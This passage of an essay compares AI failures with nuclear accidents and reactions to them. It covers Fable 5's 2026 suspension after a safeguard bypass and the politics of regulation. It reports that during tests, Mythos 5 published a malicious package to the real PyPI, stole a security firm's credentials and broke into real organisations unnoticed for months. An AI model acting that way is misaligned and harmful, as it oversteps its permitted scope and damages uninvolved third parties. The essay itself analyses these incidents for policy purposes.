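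Even without AI, a fault shared by many computers can do damage quickly. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update hit about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

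CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer because computers that crash at startup often can't download a correction. Technicians had to restart many of the machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, one machine at a time, much as the RBMK reactors had to be refitted one by one.

A hosted AI model avoids part of this problem, since the correction only has to reach the developer's own computers. But the correction doesn't undo what the model has already done. If a faulty agent spent a night altering the accounts of 10,000 businesses, its developer could stop it in minutes, but each business would still have to work out which of its records were wrong.

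Developers can limit the damage by releasing a new model to a few customers first. This works well for obvious faults. CrowdStrike would probably have noticed its mistake after the first few hundred crashes. It works much less well for rare faults that nobody sees at the time. A model that handles 100 million requests a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every million will do so 100 times a day. If every case leads to a complaint and the developer needs 500 complaints to recognise the pattern, it will take five days. If only 1 per cent of customers have the model, there will be one case a day and it will take 500 days. The developer will have released the model to everyone long before then.

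### Withdrawing Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everybody.

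According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

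Anthropic stopped Fable 5 everywhere, corrected its safeguards and restarted it in under three weeks, which nobody could have done with a reactor design. The suspension was unusually easy because the model was only three days old and customers could go back to Anthropic's other models. If hospitals and banks had built their systems around it for two years, switching it off might have done more harm than the fault, and the company and the government would have been more reluctant to do it. The Soviet Union likewise kept its other RBMKs running partly because it needed their electricity.

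The suspension did little to remove the capability from the world. Anthropic tested a range of other models, and every one could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the weakness. These were the company's own tests, and it had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. But one of the models was Kimi K2.7, from a family that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for anyone to download, so neither Anthropic nor the American government could have withdrawn it.

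### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. Careful users will probably switch. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old version, and can remove its safeguards by training it further.

A copied file also doesn't wear out. Iodine-131 decays on its own to about a thousandth of its original amount in 80 days. If everyone who has a file passes it to one new person every 8 days, one copy becomes 1,024 in the same 80 days, all as good as the first. Real downloads are less regular, but even if the developer removes the original after a week, the number of copies elsewhere won't fall unless their owners delete them.

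A model may become less dangerous over time even if its file remains available. A model that can break into today's software will be less useful to criminals in three years if companies have fixed the weaknesses it can find, especially if defenders have better models by then. This argument is much weaker for biology. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, that help might be just as useful in ten years, because the human immune system can't be updated like software. The cost of running a large model also keeps some people from using it, though computing power has become cheaper.

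Downloaded models are safer in one respect, because they don't depend on a central supplier. The suspension of Fable 5 would not have affected a hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers, and a developer's faulty update cannot affect that hospital unless the hospital installs it. Open weights therefore make it less likely that one mistake stops everybody's systems at once. For many uses, that may be worth more than the ability to recall the model. Giving up that ability looks much worse for a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people, because the developer has to judge the danger correctly before publication and cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

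The difference between hosted and open-weight models also depends on keeping the hosted model's weights secure. If thieves copied them, the developer could switch off its own service but not the thieves' copy.

### Harm that ignores distance

The weather carried fallout to Forsmark, but the people nearest to Chernobyl generally received the highest doses. Harm from an AI system instead spreads through connections between computers, which can be hard to predict. In the clearest example, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models broke into three real organisations during tests.

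Anthropic describes how the booby-trapped program mentioned earlier came to run on 15 real systems. Its model Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company and found instructions for the company's new developers to install a certain program from PyPI, the public library of Python software. The program didn't exist, so the model wrote a malicious one, gave it the same name and published it so that the company's computers would install it. The model treated the library as part of the exercise, but it was the real PyPI.

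One of the 15 systems belonged to a security firm that routinely installs new programs to scan them for malicious code. The program sent the firm's login details back to the model, which used them to get further into the firm's systems. The model had not targeted the firm and had no information about it beforehand, and the firm's location made no difference.

The damage was small, partly because PyPI's own security systems removed the program after about an hour. This is good evidence that ordinary defences outside an AI system can contain its mistakes. However, in another test a model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many organisations the model tried to reach.

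The break-ins also stayed hidden for a worryingly long time. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Chernobyl's fallout was detected after two and a half days because any radiation detector responds to it, and Sweden already had about 25 monitoring stations, set up in the late 1950s to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests. A break-in can be harder to detect, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look exactly like an employee.

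Software has the great advantage that people can stop and repair it quickly, but only once somebody notices the fault. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, but the internet connection had been open for months. The Leningrad accident of 1975 had a similar result because the staff at Chernobyl were given no warning, even though the ministry's commission knew about the accident at once.

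### Signs that failures stay local

With good incident reports, investigators could measure whether failures like these tend to spread or die out. Let r be the average number of other systems that each compromised system goes on to compromise, much like a reactor's multiplication factor. If r stays below 1, a failure that starts in one system will reach 1/(1 − r) systems on average, counting the first, which is 2 systems if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the failure can keep growing until people intervene or there are no systems left to compromise.

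In the PyPI case, Anthropic reports that the model then attacked only one of the organisations whose systems ran the program. That suggests a low r after the first step, but the model was looking for one piece of hidden data and wasn't trying to spread. Similar results from many incidents, including some where an agent tried to spread, would be much stronger evidence that AI failures stay local.

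Investigators would also need to know how many models share each defect. Whenever someone finds a way around one model's safeguards, independent testers could try it on a fixed set of other models and publish how many it worked on. If most techniques worked on only one model, a dangerous defect would usually affect only one developer's models. For open-weight models, police and security firms could record which version criminals used in each attack. If they rarely found versions that the developer had already corrected or withdrawn, old copies would matter less in practice than they seem to.

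How long an intruding agent goes undetected is just as important. The two organisations Anthropic contacted are evidence that victims don't usually detect one within hours and without help from its developer, though two is a very small number.

Even a long run of small incidents could be misleading about how far a failure can spread. In March 1986, a month before Chernobyl, a regulator who studied the world's power reactors would have found several damaged cores but little known harm beyond the plants. AI developers could learn more by rehearsing a serious failure. A company could withdraw one of its models for an hour, with advance notice, to find out whether every copy it controls stops, which customers have no alternative, and how long they take to recover.

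## How the public and governments react to a serious accident

Days after the meltdowns at Fukushima, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, although they were some 9,000 kilometres away. An accident can change policy far beyond the area it contaminates. Many people expect that a single AI disaster would likewise force governments to regulate the technology or end public support for it.

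The history of nuclear power only partly supports this idea. Some countries gave up their reactors after an accident abroad, while others kept building them, and the American nuclear industry was in trouble well before Three Mile Island.

### Hoping for a warning shot, or fearing one

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports the remark. Russell did not name the executive, so others cannot ask what he or she meant.

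The remark does fit Russell's view of the industry. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that each of the leading chief executives wants to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its boss. An executive in that position would want a rule that bound everybody, and might doubt that anything short of a disaster would produce one.

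Geoffrey Hinton, who forecasts an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027, has a milder form of the same hope. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the *Guardian* interview he said "we could recover from" such an attack and that it would make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice. Hinton also compared the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 to Three Mile Island, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). We can already test part of the claim, because Three Mile Island changed American opinion within weeks. If Hinton is right, the summer's incidents should have had some effect by now.

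Michael Wooldridge, quoted in Futurism, uses the *Hindenburg* to illustrate the opposite danger, that an accident could end the use of a technology. The fire killed 36 people and frightened passengers, but aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, and within about two years Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat. People could easily give up airships because they had a better way to travel. A bank or hospital that gave up AI would have to go back to older software and more staff, so it would probably tolerate a lot of bad news about AI before doing so.

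*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe, including the public and political reaction. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and many insiders expect one within six to 12 months. The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November 2026 elections and then move quickly against AI. They also expected Congress to struggle, because its members are out of touch with the technology, the economy leans heavily on AI investment, and many open-weight models are already in circulation.

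Curi writes that the executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. This is sensible, since legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever proposal is ready. It also gives the companies a chance to decide what the proposal leaves out.

OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Some security experts think the industry exaggerates. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls "far-fetched" Dario Amodei's claim that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. He wasn't responding to the companies' planning, and an attack that closed several banks for a week would require much less than taking over the internet.

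People who hope for a warning shot and people who fear one both expect a strong reaction, though they disagree about whether it would be good. Both also assume that society will still be able to react after the first disaster. Hinton, who hopes for a warning shot, says in Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there is "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity. His hope therefore depends on a recoverable disaster happening first, which nobody can ensure.

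People may draw the wrong lesson even from a survivable accident. Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to shut down a payment network. Congress might respond by making banks improve their passwords and backups. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop companies from testing powerful agents without watching them.

Governments don't always prepare for the next disaster, even after one that does enormous harm. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but Congress never provided most of the roughly $65 billion that the Biden administration requested in 2021 to prepare for future pandemics.

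### What Three Mile Island changed

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear power stations and about 30 per cent opposed it, according to polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected in 1994. Immediately afterwards, about 45 per cent were on each side. Support recovered briefly and then fell again, partly because the official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

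The amount of harm cannot explain the public's reaction, because the accident killed nobody at the time. An explosion at a small army reactor in Idaho had killed three men in 1961, and the public took far less notice.

Publicity explains much more of the public's reaction. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. Television networks gave about 40 per cent of their evening news to the crisis in its first week. The plant's owner made matters worse by offering reassurances that it then had to withdraw. One of its spokesmen said there was no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the NRC said there was. Many Americans already distrusted the industry and concluded that it was hiding something.

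Orders for new nuclear power stations in the United States had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, although people often say the accident ended their construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978. They had also cancelled dozens of earlier orders by the time of the accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Interest rates were also high, and reactors kept getting more expensive.

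The accident did make these problems worse. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required changes to half-built reactors, which added to their cost and delays. Utilities cancelled dozens more orders in the following years. It is hard to say how many of those projects would have survived without the accident, since most had the same financial troubles as projects that utilities had already abandoned.

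Public support for building reactors fell sharply, but reactors that were close to completion went ahead. The number operating in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990. Their output more than doubled, and the country got much more of its electricity from them.

The accident had a clearer effect on safety rules. A presidential commission reported within seven months, the government reorganised the NRC, and the utilities founded INPO. This happened quickly because the United States already had a nuclear regulator with the power to stop a plant. The country has no such agency for AI. After an AI disaster, Congress would have to create one or give new powers to an existing agency before anyone could apply stricter rules, and public attention might fade in the meantime.

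### Why some countries stopped and others kept building

Chernobyl and Fukushima offer a better test than Three Mile Island because many governments had to respond to each accident at the same time.

Italy held a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. Its three questions were technical. One was about the government's power to choose a site for a power station when the local council objected, and none asked whether to close the existing reactors. Roughly 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each question. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 1990. The decision was fairly easy because Italy got only a few per cent of its electricity from them. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new reactors.

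Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors was mainly a return to a plan it had dropped the year before. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed in 2000 to close every reactor and had made this law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, despite large protests, and abandoned the extension a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. Two weeks after the tsunami, the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for nearly 60 years. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023.

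Japan is the strongest evidence that an accident can change a country's nuclear policy. In 2010 its government planned to raise the nuclear share of electricity from under a third to about half by 2030. By May 2012, after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in the country had stopped. The government replaced the regulator, which had been too close to the industry, and the new one demanded much better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis. Restarts also needed the agreement of local politicians, and some courts blocked them. By the end of 2025 only 14 reactors had restarted. No strong anti-nuclear party had pushed for this change beforehand, but the accident had happened in Japan itself.

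France, by contrast, already got about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors in 1986 and was in the middle of a large building programme, which it finished. China stopped approving new plants after Fukushima, checked the ones it had, and began approving new ones again in late 2012. It had fewer than 15 reactors operating at the time of the accident and 58 in January 2026.

Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak compared several European countries in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995) and found that the strength of the public reaction to Chernobyl was unrelated to how badly its radiation had affected each country. The reaction depended more on whether opponents of nuclear power had allies. In Germany they had the Greens, and in the United States they had joined forces with the larger environmental movement. French opponents had no comparable ally, although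 nuclear power was about as popular in France as in the other countries.

On this evidence, an accident abroad tends to help whichever side is already organised. It helped German opponents of nuclear power, who were already close to succeeding, much more than French opponents. An AI disaster in one country might similarly lead to strict laws in places where campaigners and politicians had already drafted them, but only to speeches elsewhere.

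Governments also find it harder to restrict a technology once their country depends on it. Italy could close its reactors without much trouble, but France depended on its reactors too heavily to do the same. Governments may therefore find it easier to restrict AI now than in ten years, when hospitals, banks and tax offices may depend on it as heavily as France did on its reactors.

### What it cost to close reactors

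Executives who fear an overreaction can point to Germany, which closed reactors after Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, first released in 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha tried to work out what would have happened if those reactors had kept running.

The researchers used hourly records of German power stations to train a statistical model of how much electricity each station tended to produce at different levels of demand. Then they added back the lost nuclear electricity and recalculated how much the other stations would have run. They found that Germany had replaced the nuclear electricity mostly with electricity from coal, along with more imports. Finally, they estimated how much pollution the extra coal had produced and how many people that pollution had probably killed.

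Their working paper estimated that closing the reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year and cost society a total of about $12 billion a year. The version they published in 2022 puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have killed more people in four years than the 4,000 that the best-known projection attributes to Chernobyl. Both death tolls are statistical estimates.

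Defenders of the phase-out object that Jarvis and his co-authors assumed Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Many supporters of renewable energy think that closing the reactors created the political will to build wind and solar, and German coal power did fall a great deal over the following decade. If they are right, the phase-out did less harm than the study estimated. The objection is plausible, but Germany could have saved more lives by closing coal plants first and reactors later.

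It is also unclear how much of the toll to blame on the reaction to Fukushima. The 2002 law would have closed several of the oldest reactors within a few years anyway. The reaction brought those closures forward, so it can account for only some of the deaths in the later years.

Japan provides similar evidence. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that when the country's reactors stopped, electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

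The harm done by restricting AI after an accident depends on what people would use instead. Closing reactors was deadly in Germany because coal replaced them. If a government paused the training of new frontier models, most users would carry on with the current ones, and the main harm would be a delay to any benefits from the next models. If it banned AI from hospitals because of a cyberattack on a bank, doctors might lose tools that were saving lives. A government that wants to avoid Germany's mistake should avoid restricting uses of AI that would be replaced by something worse, unless those uses caused the accident.

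### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of summer 2026 resemble Three Mile Island in that they caused much more alarm than damage. The developers reacted first. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and, after further incidents, announced a broader pause for its most capable models in September. It was responding to events inside the company, and no law required either pause.

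The federal government's response was much weaker. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", settled for the voluntary White House accord in September. The accord followed months of publicity about rogue agents but left the companies to supervise themselves.

Some official actions could be mistaken for reactions to the summer's incidents because of when they made the news, but they had started earlier. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the big AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which places safety duties on frontier developers, in December 2025, though it takes effect in January 2027. California passed its own law on frontier AI a few months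 before New York's was signed.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a clearer case of incidents leading to government action, because the complaint is about the incidents themselves. But the strongest federal intervention of the year, the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, followed a demonstration of a weakness rather than an accident. Governments therefore sometimes act before a disaster, even under a president who dislikes regulation.

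It is too early to say the incidents have failed to produce national regulation. The commission on Three Mile Island took seven months to report, and seven months will not have passed since the attack on Hugging Face until February 2027. But President Carter appointed that commission within two weeks of the accident in 1979, while Trump responded to a similar amount of alarm by asking the companies to regulate themselves.

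### What Americans thought before and after

The best before-and-after figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60 per cent in December 2025 to 66 per cent in October 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could produce a difference of up to about four points, so the rise is probably real but small.

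How much people care has changed far more. Navigator Research asked respondents to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 per cent included AI. The share rose to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, which put AI level with crime and taxes but far below the cost of living, at 61 per cent.

In 1979, by contrast, Three Mile Island turned many supporters of nuclear power into opponents. Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the summer's incidents, so there were fewer minds to change, and the incidents mainly moved AI higher among the public's concerns. That may matter more to politicians, who can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold but few vote on.

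The timing makes it hard to attribute the increases to the incidents alone. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first break-ins in July, and the biggest increases came after August. By then there had been more incidents, but Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down, and an election campaign was under way. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) links the recent growth of the debate to companies' disclosures of attacks by AI agents. Nearly seven in ten of the likely Georgia voters surveyed, including 61 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

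Voters worry about jobs and data centres as well as hacking. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and about two-thirds opposed building more data centres in the country. Data centres became an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration. Support for more regulation in polls may therefore come from voters worried about their electricity bills as well as from those worried about rogue agents.

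Public distrust may be the closest parallel with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* on a University of Southern California survey in which 71 per cent of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centres. An AI company that had to retract a reassuring statement during a crisis, as the owner of Three Mile Island did, would already have very little public goodwill.

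It is less clear who would benefit politically. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a national poll from late September in which 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to deal with AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Unlike German opponents of nuclear power, American supporters of AI regulation don't yet have a party that voters associate with their cause. But they have backing from voters in both parties, which could make a law easier to pass if politicians decide to act.

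### What would count against the claim

The prediction that an AI disaster "will change everything" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that if an AI accident kills at least 100 people or shuts down essential services for a week, the country where it happens will pass a binding national law on frontier AI within two years.

If Congress passed an AI law after a disaster, that alone would not prove that the disaster had changed politicians' minds, because the law might have been coming anyway. Researchers could therefore record now which bills are before Congress and how much support each has. Curi reports that a proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" for advanced AI already has support from both parties and some of the industry, while proposals to pause or ban advanced AI are more extreme. If Congress adopted a kill switch after a disaster, the disaster might only have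 sped it up. A law pausing frontier AI would be much better evidence that politicians had changed their minds because of the disaster.

Whether a disaster would end public support for AI needs a separate test, and the best measure is what people do, since Americans became much less keen on building reactors after 1979 but went on using more nuclear electricity. If the number of people using AI fell after an accident but returned to its earlier trend within a year, Wooldridge's comparison with the *Hindenburg* would look wrong. Investment is a less reliable measure because it could fall for other reasons. Kennedy describes investors who already fear that AI is a bubble. If the bubble burst soon after an accident, people would probably blame the accident, as they blamed Three Mile Island for a decline in reactor orders that had begun five years earlier.

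An attack that reached several countries at once would provide the most useful evidence, as Chernobyl did. Researchers could rank the countries by damage, news coverage and prior support for AI regulation, and see which ranking best matched the laws that followed. If the worst-hit countries passed the strictest laws regardless of their earlier politics, that would support the view that disasters force regulation. The nuclear record suggests that prior support for regulation would be a better predictor, except perhaps in a country that suffered as directly as Japan did in 2011.
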